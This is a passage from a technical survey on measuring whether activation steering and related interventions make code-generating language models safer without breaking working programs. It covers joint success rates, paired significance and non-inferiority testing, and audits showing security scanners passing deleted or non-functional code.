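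The measure, secure-pass@k, is pass@k with a stricter count. If s of the n programs for a task pass every functional test and the security check, then

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

As in pass@k, C(n, k) is the number of combinations, not the correctness rate. For k = 1, the formula reduces to s/n, the joint success rate on that task.

Larger values of k are harder to justify here than for ordinary code. In Al Mamun and Uddin's tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 48.6% on their equivalent measure at k = 1 and 65.5% at k = 5. But the higher score is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs both works and is secure, and a vulnerability is usually harder to notice than a crash.

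Many papers also report a conditional rate, which is the share of correct programs that are secure:

secure given correct = J / C

This rate can rise while joint success falls. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct, and 60 of those 80 are also secure. The conditional rate is 60/80 = 75%. After an intervention, only 40 of 100 programs are correct, but 38 of those are secure. The conditional rate rises to 38/40 = 95%, while the number of programs that are both correct and secure falls from 60 to 38.

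This has happened with several published methods. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests DeepGuard, which combines fine-tuning with a small bias towards secure tokens during generation. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method, compares it with SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure code. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier figures for INDICT, in which critic models review the code. None of the three methods uses a steering vector of the kind described above, but the arithmetic is the same. The first figure in each cell is for the unmodified model.

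| Method and model | Correct | Secure | Secure given correct | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuard, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 63.3% → 39.0% | 84.2% → 98.7% | 90.8% → 100.0% | 57.5% → 39.0% |
| SafeCoder, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 91.0% → 63.9% | 78.0% → 87.0% | 76.5% → 82.3% | 69.6% → 52.7% |
| INDICT, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.1% → 48.1% | 68.7% → 84.4% | 71.9% → 84.0% | 61.2% → 40.4% |

The DeepGuard row comes from 12 tasks whose types of weakness were missing from Wang and colleagues' training data. On their 17 main tasks, DeepGuard raised the same model's joint success from 57.6% to 69.6%, so the row illustrates a problem with the measures but is not enough to judge the method.

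Even the "secure" column may overstate the intervention's benefit in the first two rows, because it is usually computed only over programs that parse. If 80 of 100 programs are secure before an intervention, and afterwards only 50 parse and 48 of those are secure, this rate rises from 80% to 96%.

The conditional rate is useful to a developer who tests every program and throws away the failures, because it measures what share of the remaining programs are insecure. It is a poor way to compare two models, though, since each model is judged on a different set of programs. If an intervention makes a model fail all the difficult tasks, its correct programs all come from easy tasks, where secure code may also be easier to write.

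The conditional rate also depends on how it is averaged across tasks. Gadey and colleagues compute it for each task, counting a task with no correct programs as zero, and then average the results. Suppose there are two tasks with ten programs each. The first has 8 correct programs, 6 of which are secure, and the second has none correct. Their method gives (0.75 + 0)/2 = 37.5%, while pooling all the programs gives 6/8 = 75%. Wang and colleagues define their rate as a per-task average, but the values they print equal joint success divided by correctness, which is the pooled rate. Conditional rates from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same benchmark.

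### Items fixed and items broken

An evaluator normally gives the same tasks to the model with and without the intervention. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for example, puts the same 164 programming problems through every condition. The results then come in pairs, and each task falls into one of four groups: correct both times, wrong both times, fixed (wrong before, correct after) or broken (correct before, wrong after). With f fixed, b broken and N tasks in total,

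change in correctness = (f − b) / N

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. A repair method fixed 8 and broke 1, while 7 were correct and 4 were wrong either way, so correctness rose by 7/20, or 35 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, uses only the nine tasks that changed. If the method made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The chance that at least eight of the nine would go the same way is then 20/512, or about 0.04, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

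McNemar's test has several versions, which can give different results in borderline cases. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one comparison of two models has a p-value of 0.049 with the approximate version and 0.054 with the exact one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact version detects real differences less often than the approximate version, so it is more likely to miss harm.

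An average score can stay the same even when many individual answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Another pair of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* had almost exactly the same score on one benchmark but differed on 241 questions, with one model right on 121 of them and the other right on the remaining 120. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models each answered 433 questions in Persian and in English. Each model answered between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions (roughly 59 to 85) correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the total scores.

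These comparisons are between models or languages, and an intervention may change more or fewer answers, but the same thing could easily happen with steering. If a vector fixes ten programs and breaks ten others, the average doesn't change, but a user who relied on one of the broken programs is worse off. The fixed programs might also all be short exercises and the broken ones all long programs, in which case a real loss would not show up in the average.

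Some of these changes are noise. When a model picks its tokens at random, its score can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models (Chandrahas, 2026, *evalci*). An evaluator can measure this noise by running the unmodified model twice and counting how many tasks change. If 15% change between those two runs, then a 17% change between the unmodified and the steered model is little evidence that steering had an effect.

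Both the count of changes and the net difference are worth reporting because they measure different things. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on whether clinical AI agents treat groups of patients differently, notes that a bare count of changed decisions doesn't show their direction. In its simulations, though, McNemar's test had almost no power to detect effects that helped in some cases and hurt equally in others.

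### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A test for a difference assumes there is none, and a non-significant result means only that the data weren't strong enough evidence to reject that assumption. With few tasks, the test will usually miss all but large differences.

Yan and Yao ran unit tests on their programs for 51 cross-site scripting tasks. Under DuoSteer, the share that passed fell from 86.3% to 78.4%, or from 44 programs to 40. That loss could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level. Even if steering broke four programs and fixed none, the exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The smallest loss that could be significant is six programs broken and none fixed, which is nearly 12 percentage points on 51 tasks.

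A confidence interval is more informative. If d = (f + b)/N is the share of tasks that changed either way and Δ = (f − b)/N is the net change, the 95% interval is approximately

Δ ± 1.96 × √((d − Δ²) / N)

Suppose 100 tasks show ten fixes and ten breaks. Then d = 0.20 and Δ = 0, and the interval is ±1.96 × √(0.20/100), or about ±9 points. The difference is not significant, but the result is still compatible with a loss of almost one program in eleven. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 1,900 tasks, from 0.20 × (1.96/0.02)².

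DuoSteer's product score on path traversal fell by 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from −13.7 to +2.8. Yan and Yao correctly describe this as no significant change in either direction, but the interval still allows for a loss of more than 13 points. Judging by their other intervals, their p-value of 0.92 comes from a one-sided test for an improvement. In such a test, a value close to 1 points towards harm and is not strong evidence that nothing changed. The corresponding test for a loss would give about 0.08.

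### Non-inferiority testing

Somebody who wants to claim that an intervention does no meaningful harm needs a test that starts from the opposite assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes non-inferiority testing for cases where a new model has some other advantage, such as lower cost, and only needs to be not much worse than the old one. A safety intervention fits this description well. The procedure is:

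1. Before seeing any results, choose a non-inferiority margin M, the largest loss that would be acceptable.
2. Take as the starting assumption that the intervention reduces correctness by M or more.
3. Run the model with and without the intervention on the same tasks, and compute the interval for the change.
4. Claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies above −M.

With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 would pass. The 100-task example would fail because its interval reaches almost to −9, even though the two averages are identical. An interval from −4 to −1 would also pass. It shows that the intervention does some harm, but less than the limit set in advance.

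A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming non-inferiority. A small experiment will usually fail this test, whereas in an ordinary test it makes "no significant difference" easier to report.

Planning for an interval of exactly ±M isn't enough, however. Suppose the intervention truly makes no difference on average. The measured change will still fall slightly below zero about half the time, and then the lower end of the interval falls below −M and the test fails. To have an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs approximately

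N = d × (1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

where 0.84 is the figure from the normal distribution that corresponds to 80%. With 20% of tasks changing and no true loss, the requirements are:

| Margin | Tasks for an interval as wide as the margin | Tasks for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 77 | 157 |
| 5 points | 307 | 628 |
| 2 points | 1,921 | about 3,900 |

If only 10% of tasks change, these numbers halve. If the true loss is 1 point, a margin of 2 points leaves only 1 point of room, and the last figure roughly quadruples. On a benchmark of 164 problems where 20% change, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance of passing is about 10 points, and many developers would consider a loss of that size serious.

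The margin should be set before the results are known, because otherwise it can be chosen to fit them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, includes a related test for equivalence, which must rule out large differences in both directions. All five intervals, widened to 98% to allow for making five claims at once, fell within a margin of ±7 points. But a reviewer suggested that margin after the researchers had inspected the main results, and nobody had shown that 7 points was negligible in practice. The researchers acknowledge this and label the test exploratory.

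Missing results also need a rule fixed in advance. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for medical data in which one result of a pair may be missing. In a steering experiment, a result might be missing because a program timed out or because the judge could not parse the answer. The intervention may well have caused that, so dropping the pair could hide the harm the test is meant to detect. Counting the output as a failure is usually more sensible.

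N is the number of separate tasks. Drawing several programs for each task reduces the random variation within that task, but five programs for one task give less information than one program for each of five tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin drew five programs per task, and with one model, GPT-OSS, their repair step fixed 13 programs and broke 7, four of which came from a single task. Treating all 20 changes as independent would make the result look more precise than it is, so the interval has to allow for the grouping by task.

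## Experiments that test the code a steered model writes

A few research groups have steered code models and then measured both the property that steering targeted and correctness on the same programs. Yan and Yao's DuoSteer experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, introduced in the previous section, are among the most detailed. They include a type of code weakness on which the method failed.

### How DuoSteer chooses where to steer

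Yan and Yao first needed safe and vulnerable programs for the same tasks. They took tasks from four existing datasets and had the model write ten programs for each under an ordinary prompt and ten under a prompt that asked for a vulnerability. They labelled the programs with CodeQL and matched safe ones with vulnerable ones, which gave 9,342 pairs. In 4,260 of these, both programs came from the same ordinary prompt. The steering vectors come only from these 4,260 pairs, so they should not pick up differences between the two prompts. Yan and Yao used the other 5,082 pairs only to find where to steer.

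Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, units that each bring in different information from earlier tokens, so there are 1,024 places to add a vector. One way to choose among them is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a head's activations whether a program is safe. But a head may carry information that the model doesn't use when it writes. Yan and Yao therefore also ran a knockout test:

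1. Give the model a prompt followed by a safe program, and record the average log-probability of the program's tokens. Do the same with a vulnerable program.
2. Subtract the second figure from the first. The result, called the margin, is positive if the model favours the safe program.
3. Set one head's output to zero and compute the margin again.
4. Average the change over many pairs. If the margin falls, the head was pushing the model towards safe code.

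Suppose the averages are −0.50 for the safe program and −0.60 for the vulnerable one, a margin of 0.10. If zeroing a head changes them to −0.55 and −0.58, the margin falls to 0.03, so the head was raising the safe program's average relative to the vulnerable one's.

Heads' probe scores were almost unrelated to their knockout effects, with a correlation between the two rankings of at most 0.072 in either direction for any type of weakness. On cross-site scripting, a safety vector cut the share of vulnerable programs by 37.3 percentage points when the researchers added it at the heads with the largest knockout effects, but by only 2.0 points at the heads with the best probe scores. But they ran the knockout test on only the 256 heads with the best probe scores, so they may have missed important ones among the other 768.

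### One vector for safety and another for correctness

The test set has 274 questions from the SecCodePLT benchmark, 70 on path traversal and 51 on each of the other four types. CodeQL again checks safety and GPT-4.1 checks correctness, with instructions to ignore security problems so that one flaw does not count twice.

A safety vector used alone often did more harm than good. On path traversal (CWE-022), the share of vulnerable programs fell by 5.8 percentage points (4 fewer out of 70), while the share of correct programs fell by 18.6 points (13 fewer). On code injection, the share of vulnerable programs fell by 17.7 points, but the number of correct programs dropped from 13 to 5 out of 51.

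Yan and Yao think the safety vector also disturbs nearby components that affect correctness. Their solution is a second vector, which they compute from about 400 pairs for each type of weakness. Both programs in a pair are safe, but only one is correct, so the difference between them should have little to do with security. They run the knockout test again to find the heads that matter most for correctness, and change each selected head's output z to

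z′ = z + αₛvₛ/σ + α꜀v꜀/σ

Here vₛ and v꜀ are the safety and correctness vectors, αₛ and α꜀ are their strengths, and σ is the typical spread of that head's activations. Each term applies only at the heads chosen for it. The two sets of heads overlap somewhat, and a head in both receives both vectors.

Yan and Yao tried a simpler method, a single vector that points from vulnerable, incorrect programs to safe, correct ones. It scored worse than DuoSteer on all five types. At strengths above 3, the model produced empty strings, repeated tokens or text that was not code.

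The table shows how three defences, steering, prompting and fine-tuning, changed the shares of vulnerable and correct programs, in percentage points. The prompting defence lists security mistakes for the model to avoid. Fine-tuning used 5,000 safe and correct programs that the model had written itself.

| Weakness | Safety vector only | DuoSteer | Prompt with hints | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
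| Path traversal (CWE-022) | vulnerable −5.8, correct −18.6 | vulnerable −2.9, correct −11.5 | vulnerable −11.5, correct −21.5 | vulnerable −7.2, correct −20.0 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | vulnerable −37.3, correct −11.8 | vulnerable −51.0, correct −7.9 | vulnerable −39.2, correct −3.9 | vulnerable +15.7, correct −17.7 |
| Code injection (CWE-094) | vulnerable −17.7, correct −15.7 | vulnerable −13.8, correct +2.0 | vulnerable −25.5, correct −11.8 | vulnerable −3.9, correct −23.5 |
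| Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) | vulnerable +1.9, correct +19.6 | vulnerable +1.9, correct +19.6 | vulnerable +3.9, correct −7.9 | vulnerable +13.7, correct +9.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | vulnerable −45.1, correct −3.9 | vulnerable −64.7, correct +35.3 | vulnerable −52.9, correct −43.1 | vulnerable −41.2, correct −13.7 |

DuoSteer's best result is on unsafe deserialization, where the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero and the share of correct programs rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. The score on the benchmark's unit tests also rose, from 62.7% to 88.2%. The safety vector alone had slightly reduced correctness here, so adding the second vector improved it substantially.

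On path traversal, DuoSteer did less damage than the safety vector alone, but it still removed only 2 vulnerable programs while losing 8 correct ones, possibly because the safe programs in the training pairs avoid the weakness in many different ways. In most of the deserialization pairs, the safe program replaces a dangerous function with a safer one, so averaging the pairs gives a consistent direction. In more than half of the path traversal pairs, GPT-4.1 could not identify a single main fix. This explanation fits the two extreme cases, but Yan and Yao proposed it after seeing the results and had only five vulnerability types to compare. The failure may also be specific to the model. On Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, DuoSteer reduced path traversal vulnerabilities by 2.9 points and raised correctness by 5.7.

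Methods other than steering also reduce correctness. The hints reduced it on all five types, and on deserialization they cut the number of correct programs from 30 to 8 out of 51. Fine-tuning reduced it on four types. A developer who wants safer code may therefore have to accept some loss of correctness with any of these methods, so the useful comparison is how much each one loses. The table slightly favors DuoSteer, though, because the researchers tuned it separately for each type and gave each alternative a single configuration.

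### Choosing the settings on the test questions

The way DuoSteer was tuned is also a reason to doubt the size of its gains. For the main results, Yan and Yao tried different numbers of heads and different steering strengths on the 274 test questions, then reported the best configuration for each type. With 51 questions, some configurations will do well by luck, and picking the best one favours those. The researchers say these figures show what the method can achieve, not what a user should expect.

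They also ran a fairer version, choosing the settings using 100 separate pairs per type and then testing them on the same questions. The next table compares the two versions by the change in the product of the safety and correctness rates, which is only a rough guide to how often the code is both safe and correct. Yan and Yao describe the intervals as Wilson intervals, a standard type for percentages. They separately ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test questions at random to see how much the result depends on which questions were included. The last column shows the results when the model picked its tokens partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

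| Weakness | Settings chosen on the test questions (95% interval) | Settings chosen on separate pairs | First settings, with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −5.9 (−13.7 to +2.8) | −6.9 | +3.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | +38.4 (+24.5 to +52.2) | +35.2 | +47.9 |
| Code injection | +4.7 (−3.3 to +12.0) | +0.9 | +8.0 |
| Improper certificate validation | +17.2 (−1.9 to +37.1) | +11.0 | +22.2 |
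| Unsafe deserialization | +73.3 (+62.1 to +83.0) | +73.3 | +29.9 |

The two large gains are almost unchanged in the fairer test. The gain on code injection nearly disappears, and the gain on certificate validation shrinks by about a third. The bootstrap used the settings chosen on the test questions. Its one-sided p-values were below 0.0001 for the two large gains, 0.04 for certificate validation and 0.12 for code injection. Neither these p-values nor the intervals account for how the researchers chose the settings, so both are probably too optimistic.

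Sampling makes a bigger difference to the best result, the product for deserialization, which was 94.1% when the model always took the most probable token but only 39.6% with sampling. The unmodified model also did much worse with sampling, so steering still helped a lot, but many of the programs were still unsafe or incorrect.

The Qwen results are weaker overall. DuoSteer improved the product on all five types, by 4.7 to 20.1 points, but only the interval for cross-site scripting excludes zero.

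### When more secure code means fewer working programs

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) uses joint success as its main measure, so readers don't have to estimate it from two separate rates. Its method, SCS-Code, adds a single vector at one layer. To compute the vector, the researchers show a model a secure and an insecure version of some Python code, labelled A and B, and compare its activations when the answer is the secure version with its activations when the answer is the insecure one. Fifty such examples were enough. They choose the layer where adding the vector changes the most answers to such questions, so the choice doesn't depend on the test programs.

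They tested six models on CodeGuard+, the benchmark with both unit tests and security checks. At a strength of 1, joint success rose for all six, by 0.9 to 7.5 points. Correctness rose for four models, barely changed for StarCoder2 and fell by 2.4 points for CodeLlama. Random vectors of the same length slightly lowered joint success in Llama-3.1-8B, so an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to explain that model's gain. The published intervals are narrow, but they cover only variation between ten runs on the same 91 tasks. A different set of tasks could change the results by more than those intervals indicate.

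Wendlinger and colleagues also varied the strength for Llama-3.1-8B. The "secure" column leaves out duplicates and programs that do not compile.

| Strength | Correct | Secure | Both correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.24% | 65.17% | 49.32% |
| 1 | 78.79% | 66.52% | 52.91% |
| 2 | 77.48% | 66.95% | 52.04% |
| 3 | 74.27% | 67.42% | 48.35% |

The model writes the most programs that are both correct and secure at a steering strength of 1. The security rate is highest at a strength of 3, but at that strength the model writes fewer such programs than it does without steering.

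A prompting method failed in the same way, but much more severely. Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security before the code that StarCoder2 had to complete. The security rate rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but correctness fell from 73.0% to 19.6% and joint success from 45.5% to 13.7%. They found that models given this comment often wrote only more comments, which gave the scanners nothing to flag.

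CWEval, a second benchmark, checks security by running the program instead of scanning it. Its tasks cover five programming languages, and the researchers used the vector from Python for all of them. Joint success rose by 1.1 to 3.3 points for all four models tested. Correctness fell by up to 1.6 points for three of them, so some of the security gain came at the expense of working programs.

### Steering the weights with task vectors

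Wang and colleagues, whose figures for earlier defences appear in the previous section, apply the same idea to a model's weights. They fine-tune one copy of the model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, using 803 pairs of programs. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, τₛ for secure code and τᵥ for vulnerable code. The new weights are

W′ = W + τₛ − θτᵥ

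where θ sets how strongly the method pushes the model away from vulnerable code. The result is a permanent change to the model, so nothing needs to be added while it generates.

With θ = 1.5, joint success on the 17 main tasks rose for all six models, although the gains varied widely:

| Model | Correct | Both correct and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 88.8% → 91.5% | 66.5% → 90.4% |
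| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.2% → 97.2% | 60.0% → 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 82.9% → 80.9% | 57.6% → 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.8% → 84.2% | 66.1% → 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 89.4% → 89.2% | 61.2% → 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 88.2% → 88.4% | 58.2% → 70.6% |

Most of these models made large gains in joint success with little or no loss of correctness. The exception, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, lost 3.6 points of correctness and gained only 2.1 points of joint success. SafeCoder, an older fine-tuning method, reached 79.3% on the same model. Higher values of θ sometimes reduced joint success, and when Wang and colleagues read the resulting programs, they found that fewer of them worked.

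They tuned the training on six separate tasks, but they seem to have picked θ = 1.5 because it had the best average on the 17 test tasks. Using one value for all six models left much less room to overfit the test tasks than tuning each model separately would have. The other 12 tasks are a better check because they weren't used to choose θ, and they cover types of weakness that were missing from the training data. Joint success again rose for all six models, by between 2.0 and 39.1 points, and so did correctness. But with only 12 tasks, a single task can move the average by more than 8 points, even with 100 programs per task.

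### Steering towards correctness itself

Some researchers steer models towards correct code instead of secure code. Steering then succeeds only when the program works, so a high success rate can't come from broken programs, as it can when the target is security. But steering may still break some programs while it fixes others.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for a feature in Gemma-2-2b that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. They then added that feature's direction to the model's activations while it solved short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each of which has three tests.

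Steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. In one case, the task was to count how often each character appears in a string. The unmodified model's code returned zero for every character, while the steered model wrote a loop that counted them. The two percentages match 11 fixed out of 272 and 17 broken out of 116, which would lower the pass rate from 29.9% to about 28.4%. This net loss is not statistically significant (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.34). The paper calls the 4.04% significant, but its test compares that rate with zero and leaves out the broken programs. The researchers also chose the steering strength that fixed the most programs, with no penalty for breaking others, so a lower strength might have done less harm.

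These rates also show why the same intervention may suit a weak model better than a strong one. If the model already solves a share p of the problems, the change in its pass rate is

(1 − p) × 4.04% − p × 14.66%

This is positive only when p is below about 22%. A model that solved 90% of the problems would lose almost 13 points, because it has many more correct programs to break than wrong ones to fix. The exact rates would probably differ for a stronger model, but the problem is general.

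Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when another feature predicts an error. Their predictor looks too weak for this, though the approach would be sensible with a good one. It catches 98.5% of wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flags are wrong. Since about 70.1% of all the programs are wrong, flagging every program would do about as well. Steering only the flagged programs would therefore protect very few of the correct ones.

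The steering direction also may not represent correctness. Removing it from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. But the broken programs often turned into comments or empty text, so the model may need this direction to write code at all.

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2026) reports better results with a single direction in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, adding the direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% in the 1.5B model and 11.0% in the 7B model. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. These opposite effects are good evidence that the direction influences correctness. The gains also account for any programs that steering broke, which a count of repairs does not. However, they are the largest changes observed,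 so a typical setting would do less well.

A test set can also make it impossible to detect harm from steering. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied a smaller task, filling in a missing type label, such as "str" for text. They started with programs that StarCoderBase handled correctly and made harmless edits, such as renaming a variable, until it gave the wrong type. In the 1B model, steering then corrected up to 90% of these errors in Python and 75% in TypeScript. Accuracy before steering was zero by design, so the test could only detect improvements. Measuring harm would require a second set of programs that the model gets right without steering.

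### Hardware code checked by simulation

Chip designers write code that specifies what a circuit should do at each clock tick, and a design that is off by one tick may be useless. In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) steered models towards correct hardware code and checked the designs by simulating them.

To find the right attention heads, they compared what each head attended to in a correct design and an incorrect one. They then subtracted the difference between two correct designs that were written differently, so that a head would not score highly just for reacting to style. For the 30 highest-scoring heads, they computed the average activations for correct designs, μ, and moved the current activations X part of the way there:

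X′ = X + α(μ − X), with α = 0.3

The full method pushes the activations toward the average only along the main directions in which they vary. Unlike the push from a fixed steering vector, this push shrinks as the activations approach the average, which should make it harder to overshoot.

On the VerilogEval benchmark, first-attempt correctness rose from 18.2% to 28.8% for CodeLlama-7B and from 37.1% to 48.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Switching off the selected heads hurt correctness much more than switching off the same number of random heads, so the selected heads seem to matter. First-attempt correctness peaked with about 30 selected heads and fell slightly with 40. Akyash and colleagues compared these head counts on VerilogEval itself, so the gains there may be slightly overstated.

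The gains on CVDP, a harder benchmark, are less certain. Qwen's score rose from 10.2% to 16.6%. All the published CVDP percentages fit a test of 78 problems, so Qwen would have gone from solving 8 problems to solving 13. Even if steering fixed five problems and broke none, the exact test gives p = 0.06. CodeLlama's increase from 3.8% to 5.1% would be one extra problem.

Akyash and colleagues also report that stronger steering steadily increased the model's scores for the tokens of correct reference designs. This isn't evidence that strong steering produces more working designs, because the scores of wrong tokens may have risen too. The scores were also computed on finished designs, so the model didn't have to continue from its own mistakes.

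### Larger models and longer programs

Several of these methods improved both correctness and the target property. Correctness losses were most common when researchers steered strongly toward one property and chose the strength without counting broken programs. Adding a second vector for correctness reduced the loss in most of the DuoSteer tests, and choosing the strength by joint success would have avoided it in the SCS-Code sweep. Neither step takes much extra work once the tests exist. But no setting helped with path traversal, so a developer has to test each target and each model separately.

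All of these results come from small models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer and the largest with 16 billion. Yan and Yao say it is an open question whether the same kinds of heads matter in models with 70 or 405 billion. Some of the gains in correctness may also depend on starting with a weak model. DuoSteer's best case began with 59% of programs correct, and the hardware models began with well under half correct.

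The programs are also short. Wendlinger and colleagues allow at most 400 tokens per program, Wang and colleagues allow at most 512, and SecCodePLT's tasks are isolated functions. In real work, a model often has to read other files, make changes over several turns and write many functions that depend on one another, so a small loss on each function could become serious. If steering gave each function an extra 2% chance of breaking, and the failures were independent, a program with 20 functions would have a 33% chance of containing at least one new fault. But a coding agent that runs its own tests might find and repair some of those faults. Tests on single functions can't show which effect is larger.

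## Audits that score the same code with several checkers

A joint success rate depends on which checkers are used, because checkers can disagree about the same program. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* by running four checkers on code from three published methods for making models write safer programs. SVEN learns a prefix, a short series of vectors placed in front of the prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is the closest of the three to steering. SafeCoder is the fine-tuning method described earlier, here used with CodeLlama-7B. PromSec rewrites the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, a scanner looks for weaknesses, a second network repairs them, and GPT-3.5 turns the repaired program into a new prompt. The loop repeats until the scanner finds no weaknesses or the loop reaches a limit.

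### Four checkers on the same programs

The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of weakness, from *Is Your AI-Generated Code Really Secure?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). The tests for each task check function and security together. Tessa and colleagues gave SVEN and SafeCoder 67 completion tasks, with ten attempts at each. They then ran the tests, scanned the programs with two static analysers (CodeQL and Bandit) and had GPT-4o judge the programs' security. The table shows the results for ordinary prompts, as shares of all the programs each method should have produced.

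| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Unit tests: secure and working | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Unit tests: ran but failed | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Unit tests: could not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

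CodeQL's rates are 7 to 22 times as high as the unit-test rates, so a security rate can badly mislead someone who wants usable code. The ratio doesn't measure CodeQL's errors, because CodeQL isn't meant to detect whether a program works.

Tessa and colleagues write that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs do not work, but those figures are shares of all expected outputs. The share among programs that CodeQL passed is probably higher. Of the programs expected from SVEN, only 79.4% existed, 66.3% passed CodeQL, and 46.0% could not run correctly. The overlap between the last two groups must be at least 32.9% (66.3 + 46.0 − 79.4) and at most 46.0%, so between 50% and 69% of the SVEN programs that CodeQL passed could not run correctly. The same calculation gives 44% to 57% for SafeCoder and 59% to 61% for PromSec.

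The audit's consensus table is less reliable. It is supposed to count only programs that pass all four checkers, so its figures shouldn't be higher than the unit-test figures. Yet it gives 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec, compared with 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3% on the unit tests. The first two consensus figures almost exactly match GPT-4o's rates, which suggests that the count left out the unit tests. The unit-test figures are safer upper limits on the share of programs that pass all four checkers.

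### Why deleted code passes a security scan

A static analyser checks code for dangerous patterns, often by tracing whether user input can reach a risky operation, such as opening a file or running a command. If a model deletes the risky operation, the analyser no longer has a path to report, even if the program needed that operation to work.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) gives an example in which the task was to create files that each contain a random number. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working program with path traversal weaknesses on three lines. The researchers then applied constrained decoding, a method introduced with the CodeGuard+ benchmark that pushes the model towards safe phrases as it writes. The model then produced only the import statements and the first line of the function, which contain no vulnerabilities but don't perform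 the task.

They also inspected such failures by hand. Going by their percentages, DeepSeek-Coder originally wrote 146 programs that worked but had a weakness according to at least one of three scanners. SVEN turned 69 of these into programs that passed the scanners but no longer worked, PromSec 63, constrained decoding 31 and SafeCoder 20. Removed code accounted for 75% of SVEN's failures and 92% of PromSec's. Some of the other failures were junk, such as the word "task" repeated.

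Other failures in the audit by Tessa and colleagues involve code that looks complete. PromSec wrote a function that treated a web request as a dictionary, although the task specified a different kind of object, so the program crashed. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. In another case, PromSec wrote a sound script for generating an encryption key but left out the function the task asked for, so the tests had nothing to call. A programmer could fix that quickly, so it is much less serious than an empty function, but both fail the tests.

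### Comparing the methods with unmodified models

The audit's main table shows that static analysis inflates scores, but without an unmodified baseline it can't show how much harm the three methods did.

Separate results on HumanEval, a set of short general programming problems, suggest a modest loss for SVEN. Pass@1 fell from 6.7% to 6.0% for the smallest CodeGen model, from 14.0% to 11.7% for the 2.7B model and from 18.6% to 16.9% for the largest. The 2.7B model thus produced about a sixth fewer correct programs. These problems have little to do with security, so the loss could be larger on code where the prefix has more to change.

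Wang, Luo and colleagues tested unmodified models on CodeSecEval, which gives a rough baseline for the audit. CodeGen-6B passed 2.1% of the 67 completion tasks, and CodeLlama-7B-Instruct passed 9.6%. GPT-3.5 passed 10.7% when it repaired the insecure programs from all 180 tasks. SafeCoder's 3.0% in the audit looks like a real loss from CodeLlama's 9.6%, but SVEN's 5.8% and PromSec's 13.3% are slightly above the figures for CodeGen and GPT-3.5. The model versions, prompts and settings differ, so small gaps mean little. Still, unmodified models also fail most of these tasks, so the methods probably did not cause most of the failures. In an expanded version of the benchmark, even GPT-5 passed both kinds of test on only 3.5% of the completion tasks.

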